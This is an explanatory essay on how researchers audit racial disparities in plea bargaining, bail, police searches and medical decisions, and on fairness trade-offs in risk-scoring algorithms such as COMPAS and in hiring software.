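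The recorded arrest offence may also be biased. If officers record more serious offences for Black suspects than for others who did the same things, adjusting for the recorded offence hides part of the gap. Rehavi and Starr think this error is more likely than the reverse, though they can't rule out the reverse.

Their results also differ from the Commission's, and the difference is hard to explain. After adjusting for the facts of the case, they found a racial gap in how long people stayed in prison but not in who went there. The Commission found that most of the gap came from the choice between prison and probation. Either result could be right for its own cases, because the studies cover different years and different mixes of crimes, and only one of them begins at arrest.

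### A race-blind prosecutor

Police bias could affect a plea bargain even if the prosecutor, unlike those in Rehavi and Starr's study, didn't know the defendant's race. *Contagious Discrimination* (Lu and Mungan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how. In the model, defendants decide whether to accept an offer by comparing it with the likely result of a trial, and one attraction of a trial is the chance of keeping a clean record. That chance is worth less to people who expect the police to arrest them again, since they may soon lose the clean record anyway.

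In the model, the longest sentence that a defendant with no record would accept is:

longest acceptable sentence = qz − (1 − q)s − (1 − q)(1 − pq)s

Here q is the chance of conviction at trial, z is the sentence after a conviction, and s is the harm a criminal record does in each of two periods, now and later. p is the chance that police will charge the person in the later period. The first term is the expected sentence from a trial, and the others subtract the value of possibly keeping a clean record now and later.

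Suppose q is 50%, z is 40 months, and each period with a record is as bad as 10 months in prison. A defendant with a 20% chance of a later charge would accept up to 10.5 months (20 − 5 − 4.5). One with a 60% chance would accept up to 11.5 months (20 − 5 − 3.5). If the prosecutor bargains each of them to the limit, the second gets an extra month for the same crime. The same thing happens if the defendants expect biased policing but are mistaken.

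The model assumes that prosecutors can find each defendant's limit through bargaining. If they offered everybody 11 months instead, the second defendant would accept and the first would go to trial, so the bias would affect who pleads guilty rather than the length of the offer. Lu and Mungan have no data of their own on the size of either effect, and in this example a very large difference in policing adds only a month. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the tests described so far could easily miss it. A prosecutor who makes the same opening offer for identical files would look fair in an experiment, and a researcher who adjusted for the terms of the plea agreement would find nothing wrong with the sentence.

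Lu and Mungan conclude that training judges and prosecutors to be unbiased isn't enough. They also worry that if police decide whom to arrest partly from sentencing statistics, the longer sentences that one group accepts may seem to justify arresting more of its members.

### What a judge answers for

A judge could reply that the court isn't responsible for any of this. The judge didn't make the arrest or choose the charge, and where a mandatory minimum applies, the law forbids a shorter sentence. On this view, blaming the judge for the whole 9% gap would be like blaming a hospital for illnesses its patients already had when they were admitted.

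This is a good reply to someone who wants to assess the judge. Jackson similarly argues that when an outside body ranks clinics by how well they control blood pressure, without adjusting for how sick their patients were, it punishes clinics that serve poor areas and encourages clinics to avoid difficult cases. An audit of judges should likewise adjust for binding constraints such as mandatory minimums, but an audit of the whole justice system should not, because the police, the prosecutor and the judge all act for the same state, and the defendant serves the whole sentence. Otherwise each official could pass an audit while the disparity between groups from arrest to prison remained.

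The reply also has limits for the judge. Hellman's proposed duty not to compound injustice would give a judge some reason to avoid adding to the harm of a biased charge. But the statistics don't show which defendants prosecutors overcharged. A judge who shortened every Black defendant's sentence by 9% would be treating people according to a group average, which American law forbids.

About 97% of federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers often agree on a version of the facts that determines the recommended sentence. Judges can examine the facts themselves and don't have to accept that version, but Rehavi and Starr report that most federal judges typically accept it. Because this is the judge's own decision, even a judge who answers only for the sentencing stage is partly responsible for disparities that lawyers negotiate into the facts.

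## Checking decisions against what happened afterwards

An auditor who adjusts for the facts of each case has to choose the right facts, and some of them are never recorded. The economist Gary Becker, who wrote about discrimination from 1957 on, proposed comparing outcomes instead. If a bank holds Black applicants to a higher standard than white ones, the Black applicants who get loans will be unusually safe borrowers and will repay more often than white borrowers. To check this, an auditor needs to know only who got a loan and who repaid it. Researchers have since applied this outcome test to police searches, hiring, publishing and bail.

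### The last person released

Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose risk of misconduct, meaning missing court or getting arrested again, is below 20%. The riskiest people she releases from each group should then have a risk of just under 20%. Economists call these people marginal, because a slightly stricter judge would have detained them. If the marginal white defendants instead have a risk of 25% and the marginal Black defendants 15%, she is applying a stricter standard to Black defendants.

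Court records rarely show how close a decision was, so most auditors have compared averages, which can mislead them badly. In this example each group has two halves with different risks:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the safer half | 5% | 15% |
| Risk in the riskier half | 15% | 18% |
| Judge's limit | 20% | 20% |
| Share released | 100% | 100% |
| Average misconduct after release | 10% | 16.5% |

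The judge applied a single limit and released everybody, but an auditor who compared 10% with 16.5% would conclude that she releases only the safest members of X. The averages differ because of people well below the limit, whose release was never in doubt. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Even Becker's principle about the last person released works only if both groups include people close to the limit, and here the riskiest person has a risk of 15% in X and 18% in Y.

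Equal averages can also hide a double standard. If Y's risks were instead 10% and 14%, and the judge kept her 20% limit for X but used 12% for Y, she would release everyone in X and only the safer half of Y. Average misconduct would be 10% in both released groups, even though she had detained people from Y with a 14% risk and released people from X with a 15% risk.

The same problem arises in medicine, where a high rate of positive COVID-19 tests in one racial group doesn't prove that its members had to be sicker to get a test. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) points out that infection was much more common among Black people than white people. Black people's tests could therefore come back positive more often even if doctors used the same threshold for everyone, such as a 10% chance of having the disease.

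### Estimating the limit itself

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel tried to estimate the limits directly from police searches of drivers in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016). In their model, an officer judges how likely a driver is to have drugs, weapons or other contraband, and searches if that likelihood is above a limit. A lower limit is harsher on drivers, which is the reverse of bail.

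For each racial group in each police department, the model has three unknowns: the limit, the group's average risk, and how widely the risks are spread. The records give only two figures, the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find something. Simoiu and her colleagues illustrate the problem with invented groups of red and blue drivers. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue ones, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a limit of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue, which is bias against red drivers. But if blue drivers' risks are more spread out, the same figures fit limits of 30% for red and 25% for blue, which is bias against blue drivers.

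To get around this, the threshold test assumes that the risks of, say, Black drivers in Raleigh combine something common to Black drivers across the state with something common to all drivers in Raleigh. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this cuts the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, and the records supply 800 facts. The results for 4.5 million stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014 were as follows:

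| Driver | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated limit for a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Black and white drivers succeeded almost equally often, yet the estimated threshold for searching Black drivers was less than half as high. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%), so the ordinary outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against Black drivers, with estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. Simoiu and colleagues think the threshold test's result is the better one, partly because stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to lead to a search prompted by the officer seeing suspected contraband. Such searches succeed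 unusually often, which would raise the average success rate for Black drivers.

That explanation is plausible, but the threshold test still depends on the assumed shape of the risks, and Goel later criticized it for this. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose combining a comparison of decision rates with a comparison of outcomes. Suppose a bank applies one standard to everybody. If applicants from Y are generally safer than those from X, they should get loans more often. If they are generally riskier, those who get loans should repay less often. So if Y's applicants get loans less often and also repay more often, the bank must be holding them to a higher standard.

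This argument requires the share of people who belong to X to keep rising or keep falling as risk increases. The red and blue drivers don't meet this condition, because blue drivers are overrepresented among both the safest and the riskiest. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, though they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

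The combined test is inconclusive when its two parts give conflicting results, which happens often. In New York City, judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants, which suggests bias against Black defendants. But the Black defendants they released were 6.6 percentage points more likely than the released white defendants to miss court or be arrested again, which an auditor using Becker's test would interpret as leniency toward Black defendants.

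### A judge with more than one aim

Some economists have tried to identify the marginal defendants. A 2018 study by David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used courts that assigned cases to judges roughly at random. If one judge is slightly more lenient than another, the extra defendants she releases are close to the margin, and researchers can compare how the Black and white defendants in that group behave.

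This deals with the problem of averages, but *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) showed that the comparison can still go wrong when a judge cares about anything besides the risk of misconduct. Suppose a judge thinks release does less good for people with long criminal records. She accepts a risk of up to 30% from someone with no record, and lowers that limit by 5 percentage points for each point on a criminal-history scale. Each point on the scale adds 5 percentage points of risk in group X and 10 in group Y.

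The judge will release members of X up to a score of 3, where the risk and the limit are both 15%. She will release members of Y up to a score of 2, where both are 20%. The last person released from Y is riskier, so an auditor would conclude that the judge is biased against X, even though she applies the same limit to everyone with the same score. If she dislikes Y and lowers all its limits by 7.5 points, the last person released from Y will have a score of 1.5 and a risk of 15%. The last person released from X has the same risk, so the auditor would find no bias, even though the judge is now treating Y more harshly out of prejudice.

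Canay and colleagues consider two assumptions that would make the test valid. The first is that race doesn't help predict a defendant's risk once the judge has seen everything else in the case. This is hard to believe when a hearing lasts only a few minutes. The second is that each judge applies exactly the same limit to all defendants of the same race. Judges then couldn't react to a defendant's weight, accent or manner, or consider whether the likely misconduct is a missed hearing or a violent attack. Researchers can check the second assumption because it implies that misconduct among marginal defendants should rise steadily as judges become more lenient. Canay and colleagues note that the 2018 estimates don't appear to follow this pattern.

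The economist Peter Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, defends a more modest use of the test. If the law tells judges to predict one particular outcome, a difference at the margin can show that a judge isn't ranking people by any accurate prediction of it. The judge who considers criminal history for its own sake would fail the test, and arguably should if the law lets her consider only misconduct. The auditor would have found a real fault but mislabelled it. Much therefore depends on what the law tells judges to consider, and the economists disagree about that. Hull and his co-authors describe preventing misconduct as the sole legal reason for detention, while Canay and colleagues point out that most American jurisdictions also tell judges to consider how serious the misconduct might be.

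### What detained defendants would have done

Outcome tests use data only on defendants whom a judge released. Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. Researchers can't assume that they would have behaved like the released defendants, because judges try to detain the riskier ones.

The uncertainty is so large that the New York data don't show whether Black or white defendants were riskier on average. Judges released 69.5% of Black defendants, and 23.1% of all Black defendants were released and then missed court or were arrested again. The group's average risk was therefore 23.1% if none of the detained defendants would have done either after release, and 53.6% if all of them would have. The same calculation for white defendants gives a range from 20.4% to 43.7%, which overlaps much of the range for Black defendants.

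Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found a way to fill the gap. They begin by defining what they want to measure. Two defendants are alike if they would do the same thing after release, either behave or misbehave. A judge's decisions have a disparate impact if she releases white defendants more often than Black defendants who are alike in this sense:

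disparate impact = (1 − m) × gap among those who would behave + m × gap among those who would misbehave

Each gap is the white release rate minus the Black release rate, and m is the average risk among all defendants. An invented judge who hears 100 defendants from each of two groups shows how it works:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Would behave if released | 80 | 60 |
| Would behave, and the judge releases them | 72 (90%) | 48 (80%) |
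| Would misbehave if released | 20 | 40 |
| Would misbehave, and the judge releases them | 10 (50%) | 16 (40%) |
| All released | 82 | 64 |

The judge's release rates differ by 18 points. The gap is 10 points both among defendants who would behave and among those who would misbehave. With m at 30%, the disparate impact is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, or 10 points. The other 8 points arise because more members of Y than of X would misbehave. The simple outcome test would wrongly suggest that the judge favoured Y, because misconduct among the people she released was 12% in X (10 of 82) and 25% in Y (16 of 64).

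Court records include only part of this table, the numbers of released defendants who behaved and who misbehaved (72, 10, 48 and 16). They don't include the share of each group that would have misbehaved if released, which is 20% for X and 40% for Y. An auditor who knew those two averages could fill in the rest of the table, so the problem is to estimate each group's average risk.

### How lenient judges reveal average risk

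Random assignment makes it possible to estimate each racial group's average risk, because that average is then about the same in every judge's caseload. If a judge released every defendant, researchers could measure the average directly from how the defendants behaved afterwards. No judge does this, but some in New York come fairly close.

Arnold and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants the judge released, separately for Black and white defendants. Misconduct rose with leniency, as expected if lenient judges release riskier people. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct were 26% for judges who release 80% of defendants and 30% for those who release 90%, a straight line would give an average risk of 34% among all defendants.

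Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013. They estimated average risks of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants using a flexible curve, the most conservative of their main methods. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who came before the same court at about the same time. Disparate impact accounted for 4.2 of those points, or 62%, and differences in risk accounted for the other 2.6. Fitting a straight line instead gave a smaller difference in risk, which raised the disparate impact to 5.4 points.

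About 87% of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than equally risky Black defendants. This gap tended to be larger among strict judges and smaller among newly appointed ones. A judge's gap in the first half of their cases also helped predict the gap in the second half, so the differences between judges weren't mostly chance. To close the overall gap without detaining anyone else, judges would have had to release about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

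When Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for facts such as the charge and criminal record, their estimate of disparate impact fell by 17%. This drop is another example of included-variable bias, because their method had already accounted for actual misconduct, the legitimate reason for detention.

### The result without the extended curve

The weakest step is the extension to 100%, because no data show how the curve behaves there. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) includes a reanalysis, which first appeared in December 2025, that drops this step. The reanalysis assumes only that judges were assigned as good as randomly, and that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whom to release.

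Each judge's records then put limits on the average risk. If a judge releases 90% of her defendants, and 30% of all her defendants misbehave after release, the average risk must be between 30% (if none of the detained would have misbehaved) and 40% (if all would have). If another judge releases 85%, and 22% of all his defendants misbehave after release, the range is 22% to 37%. Both judges drew from the same pool of defendants, so the true average must lie in both ranges, between 30% and 37%. Adding more judges can narrow this range further.

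For New York, Kolesár and colleagues estimated that average risk was between 32.3% and 43.5% for Black defendants and between 28.1% and 39.2% for white defendants. Although these ranges overlap, the range for disparate impact was 4.0 to 8.2 points, or 1.0 to 9.6 after allowing for chance. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the original estimates suggested, but its existence doesn't depend on the choice of curve. Arnold and colleagues had calculated cruder limits of about −1 to 10 points from judges' pooled records, so comparing the judges one by one narrowed the range enough to exclude zero.

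### Bias or an accurate average?

A disparate impact of 4.2 points could come from racial bias or from statistical discrimination. Economists usually call a judge racially biased if she in effect applies different risk limits to people of different races, whether out of hostility or because of false beliefs about how risky they are. A judge who discriminates statistically applies the same limit to everyone and predicts risk accurately, but her predictions depend on each group's average risk or on the quality of the information she has about its members.

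The earlier bail judge shows the difference. She relied on accurate group averages, detaining everyone in group X and releasing everyone in group Y. She applied the same limit to both groups, so Becker would not call her biased. But most of the people she detained would have returned to court, and she released everyone in Y who would have done the same. By Arnold and colleagues' measure, her disparate impact is 100 points, the largest possible. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) also observes that tests at the margin detect bias but not statistical discrimination.

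Arnold and colleagues built a further model to separate racial bias from statistical discrimination in New York, and found both. Among marginal defendants, 65.1% of white defendants would misbehave, compared with 57.6% of Black defendants. This suggests that judges took bigger risks on white defendants, though the gap is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. Statistical discrimination worked in two directions. Black defendants' higher average risk made judges less willing to release them. But judges also found it harder to tell which Black defendants were risky, so they relied more on the group's average. Because that average was below the limit for release, this led them to release more Black defendants than they otherwise would have.

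In the model, if judges raised their release rates for Black defendants until the marginal defendants of both races were equally risky, the disparate impact would reverse, from 4.7 points against Black defendants to 4.2 points against white ones. When groups differ in average risk or in how well judges can read them, a judge generally can't ensure both that people with the same predicted risk get the same decision and that people who would behave the same way get the same decision.

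Canay and colleagues' objection applies to the part of this work that identifies bias, because that part relies on a model of what judges want. It applies less to the estimate of 4.2 points, which needs no such model but does rely on the assumption that misconduct is the only legitimate reason to detain someone. Arnold and colleagues tried several definitions of misconduct. Missing court was the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law, and counting only missed court dates gave similar results.

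### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Judges may also differ because some predict misconduct better than others. The clearest evidence for differences in skill comes from medicine. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, 2022) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Some diagnosed it much more often than others, although they received similar patients.

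Chan and his colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. They counted a case as missed if the patient turned out to have pneumonia soon afterwards. Differences in diagnosis are commonly explained by preference, with cautious radiologists calling doubtful cases pneumonia and relaxed ones not. But if radiologists differed only in preference, the cautious ones would miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms, so the finding is hard to explain unless some radiologists are less accurate than others. According to a summary by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, the researchers analyzed more than 4 million potential cases, and skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases.

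Skill also affects how cautious a radiologist ought to be. Missing pneumonia is usually worse than treating a healthy person for it. As Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains, less skilled radiologists therefore diagnose more patients, since they can't be as sure who is healthy. Some invented figures show why this makes equal diagnosis rates a poor goal. Each radiologist reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia:

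| | Pneumonia found | Pneumonia missed | False alarms | Total diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist | 90 | 10 | 30 | 120 |
| Less skilled radiologist | 85 | 15 | 135 | 220 |
| Less skilled, limited to 120 diagnoses | 60 | 40 | 60 | 120 |

The hospital could equalize the two radiologists' diagnosis rates by telling the less skilled one to diagnose only 12% of patients. That would cut her false alarms, but she would miss 40 cases instead of 15, because she can't tell which of her doubtful diagnoses to drop. Chan and colleagues concluded that improving skill works better than imposing a uniform rule about when to diagnose.

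This changes what a patient can complain about. A radiologist who is more cautious than most takes a different, perhaps reasonable, view of the risks, but one who misses pneumonia because he reads X-rays badly gives worse care. Making radiologists' diagnosis rates more alike may make that care even worse. The same could happen in a bail court if a judge is strict partly because she is bad at identifying dangerous defendants.

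### Testing for heart attacks

Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for a heart attack. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict who would turn out to have one, then compared its predictions with the doctors' decisions. When a doctor and the algorithm disagreed, the doctor might have been wrong or might have noticed something that wasn't in the records, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

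For patients who were tested, the results showed whether the test had been worthwhile. Nobody knew what tests would have found in the other patients, just as nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. But untested patients could still have heart attacks, and some did, so their outcomes were only partly hidden.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested too many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk and too few whom it rated as high-risk. Tests on the low-risk patients rarely found anything, while some of the untested high-risk patients later suffered serious heart problems or died. The untested patients might have differed from the tested ones in ways the records didn't show, so the researchers also compared shifts whose teams tested at different rates, since patients don't choose which team is on duty. This comparison supported the same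 conclusion. Doctors seemed to assess risk too simply and to put too much weight on obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

An auditor who looks only at averages could easily recommend the wrong remedy. If doctors responded to a low success rate among tests by testing fewer patients across the board, they would also stop testing some high-risk patients who need a test. Two hospitals with the same testing and success rates could also differ greatly in how many heart attacks they miss.

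### When equal risk makes cases alike

Becker's test assumes that people with equal predicted risk should get the same decision. This is close to what bail law says, but the test doesn't assess whether the risk threshold for detention is reasonable. A judge who detained everyone with more than a 2% risk of missing court would pass if she applied that threshold to every group, even though nearly all the defendants she detained just above it would have appeared in court.

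The premise that equal risk makes cases alike fits sentencing much less well. A woman who kills a violent husband may be very unlikely to offend again, while a habitual shoplifter almost certainly will. Anyone who thinks punishment should match the crime will reject a longer sentence for the shoplifter despite the higher risk, and will see nothing suspicious if two people with the same risk get different terms. Arnold and colleagues' method suits bail largely because, as they note, bail judges aren't supposed to assess guilt or punishment. Because sentencing judges are supposed to assess them, a difference in reoffending between groups of released prisoners may reflect only differences in what they had done.

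Medical decisions should often depend on how much a patient would benefit, and risk is an imperfect measure of that. Two patients may be equally likely to be having a heart attack, but one may be too frail for any treatment that a test could lead to, or may not want it. A doctor who tests only the other patient has a good reason, which an auditor comparing risks would miss.

The recorded outcome can also be biased. Imagine that 20% of released defendants in both groups commit a new crime, and that police catch half of the offenders from X but only a quarter of those from Y. The records will show misconduct rates of 10% in X and 5% in Y. An auditor would infer that the judge had released only the safest members of Y. To satisfy the auditor, the judge could release riskier members of Y or get tougher on X, the group that police already watch more closely, even though released defendants from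 both groups reoffended at the same rate. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this bias could affect their results. If New York police were more likely to rearrest Black defendants who had committed a new crime, the study overstated those defendants' risk, and the true disparate impact was larger than 4.2 points. Missed court dates depend less on the police, and an analysis using them produced similar results, which is reassuring. Algorithms that learn from arrest records have the same weakness.

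Even an accurate record of misconduct may reflect earlier unfairness, such as discrimination in housing or jobs that makes it harder for some defendants to get to court. Arnold and colleagues hold such differences fixed to isolate the disparity that bail judges add. They therefore warn that a disparate impact of zero would not show that release decisions were unaffected by discrimination elsewhere.

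## Audits of algorithms and AI models

Replacing a court's judges with one computer program removes the differences between judges but not necessarily the gap between groups of defendants. If the program misjudges a certain kind of defendant, it will misjudge every defendant of that kind. However, auditors can test a program in ways no judge would accept, such as running it on the same file a thousand times or changing one word and running it again. Such tests have shown that even a single program can be less consistent than it appears.

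### COMPAS

COMPAS is commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of another arrest from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, counting any score above 4 as "higher risk". These percentages come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

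| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants: arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk: arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Not arrested again: rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Arrested again: rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica called the software biased because of the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Defenders of COMPAS, which did not use race as an input, pointed to the second row, which shows that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score meant roughly the same thing for both races. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a published rejoinder, attributed ProPublica's conclusion to "faulty statistics and data analysis".

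Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's data overstated the share of defendants who reoffended within two years, giving 45.1% when the correct figure was 36.2%. Correcting this barely changed the error rates in the last two rows, so it didn't settle the argument.

### Why both sides could be right

An invented program with only two scores shows how the two sides could read the same data so differently. A high score means a 60% chance of another arrest and a low score means 20%, whichever group the defendant belongs to. Each group has 100 people:

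| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 | 25 |
| High score, arrested again | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Low score | 25 | 75 |
| Low score, arrested again | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| Not arrested again, but had a high score | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Arrested again, but had a low score | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet harmless members of X are four times as likely as harmless members of Y to get a high score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a cleverer program could not avoid this kind of conflict. They considered three conditions: the scores should be calibrated in each group, people who won't be arrested again should have the same average score in both groups, and people who will be arrested again should also have the same average score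 in both groups.

The core of the proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who won't be arrested again, y the average score of those who will, and p the share of the group who will. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal p:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the program predicts perfectly. So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal arrest rates. Kleinberg and his colleagues also showed that all three can nearly hold only if one of those special cases nearly holds. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the same conflict in terms of error rates, as in the argument over COMPAS.

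The theorem applies to judges as much as to software. Jung and colleagues' test of police searches resembles calibration, while Arnold and colleagues' measure for bail compares error rates. Researchers who audit human decisions have therefore been choosing between the same two criteria as those who audit software.

### Which measure tracks unfairness?

Philosophers have asked whether both measures are measures of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates, like the 60% and 14% in the example, have no bearing on fairness. He imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone with a long stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. They wrongly exclude 40 of the 80 shorter men (50%) and 20 of the 100 shorter women (20%), but they haven't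 overestimated the men's height. More men than women are tall, so more men have long strides and fewer are in the shorter group, over which the rate is calculated.

To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to admit some men with the same stride as women they turn away. Similarly, a court that detained everyone with a high score in the invented example could bring X's false positive rate down to 14% only by releasing about 57 of X's 75 high scorers, while still detaining all 25 from Y who posed the same 60% risk. Long thinks a fair procedure sets a limit that gives proper weight to the interests of everyone at risk of a wrong decision. He thinks fairness then requires a calibrated score but not equal error rates. He doesn't conclude that courts use COMPAS fairly, partly because it predicts arrests, which are an imperfect record of crimes.

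Brian Hedden argued for a similar view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), using people who each carry a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the mark and predicts heads if the chance is above half, which seems perfectly fair. Suppose room A has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while room B has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. Each room will average ten heads and ten tails. On average, the program will wrongly predict tails for one of the ten people in room A whose coins land heads, but for four of the ten in room B. The error rates differ even though both rooms average the same number of heads, and it is hard to see whom the program has treated unfairly. Hedden concluded that, of the standard measures he examined, only calibration within each group could be a requirement of fairness.

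Deborah Hellman had defended the relevance of errors in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She thinks calibration concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, but that courts must also decide how to act, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer expresses how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The invented program makes six false positives for every false negative in group X, but only two false positives for every three false negatives in group Y. Hellman would say that this suggests unfairness but does not prove it, because the court may be treating needless detention as less serious for people from X.

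Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied directly to Hedden in *People Are Not Coins* (2022). Each coin has its own true chance, whereas a risk score reflects how other people with similar records behaved. They argue that a measure could be irrelevant to predictions based on an individual's true chance and still matter for predictions based on similar people. This is a good reason not to treat the coin example as decisive, but it doesn't show that fairness requires equal error rates. Long's objection still stands, since a court can equalize the rates only by treating people with the same predicted risk differently.

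A gap in error rates is perhaps best treated as a reason to investigate. It may arise because the program has poorer information about one group, or because police arrest that group's members more readily, and checking calibration would not reveal either cause. Calibration is also an easy test to pass. A lender who scores applicants only by their neighbourhood can have calibrated scores, and so could the lenders who practised redlining.

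### Cost as a stand-in for need

A score can also be calibrated to the wrong outcome. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, gives the best-known example. American health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and a given score meant about the same cost for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and his colleagues calculated that ranking patients by health would have raised the share of Black patients in that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

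An auditor who checked only whether the program predicted costs accurately would have passed it. Its fault was that it used cost as the basis for giving help, when the allowable factor was need. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, about the findings.

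### Equally accurate models, different people

Replacing many judges with one program can still leave a person's result to chance, because several programs may be equally accurate yet disagree about individual people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this. In its smallest example, a model has two yes-or-no facts about each of 100 people, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The task is to identify the people with exactly one "yes". A model that adds up points for each answer can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Four different models are therefore 75% accurate, and each is wrong about a different 25 people. Any two of them disagree about half of the people, and everyone's result depends on which model the developer picks.

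On ProPublica's COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave over 17% of defendants a different prediction from the best model's. For 44% of defendants, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% margin was chosen. A defendant in that 44% has a complaint much like that of someone assigned a severe judge, except that the model was chosen once, before the case began.

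A newer study found less disagreement. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help decide on parole and prison conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternatives with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%.

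This is well above the minimum that accuracy guarantees. If many models each have an error rate of e, and their mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over the population, then:

average agreement ≈ 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Models with an error rate of 30% might agree only 58% of the time. The Catalan models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, even though they weighted the facts quite differently. The researchers also required every model to treat signs of rehabilitation as lowering risk, which ruled out some of the odder alternatives. Such agreement makes a prediction less arbitrary but no more accurate, since the models shared most of their mistakes.

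Most of the disagreement between models concerned people close to the line between high and low risk. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who didn't return to prison and missed 31% of those who did. The existing tool wrongly flagged only 5% but missed 84%. The proposal suits decisions about punishment well, although it carries a risk to public safety. In a programme like the one Obermeyer studied, where a high score brings extra care, the same principle would mean using the highest score.

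### Rejected by every firm

Creel and Hellman warned that shared software could shut the same people out of every job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software assessed applicants by how they played online games. The software recommended against 42% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and of those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, about 3% of the first group and one in 6,000 of the second would have been rejected for every position.

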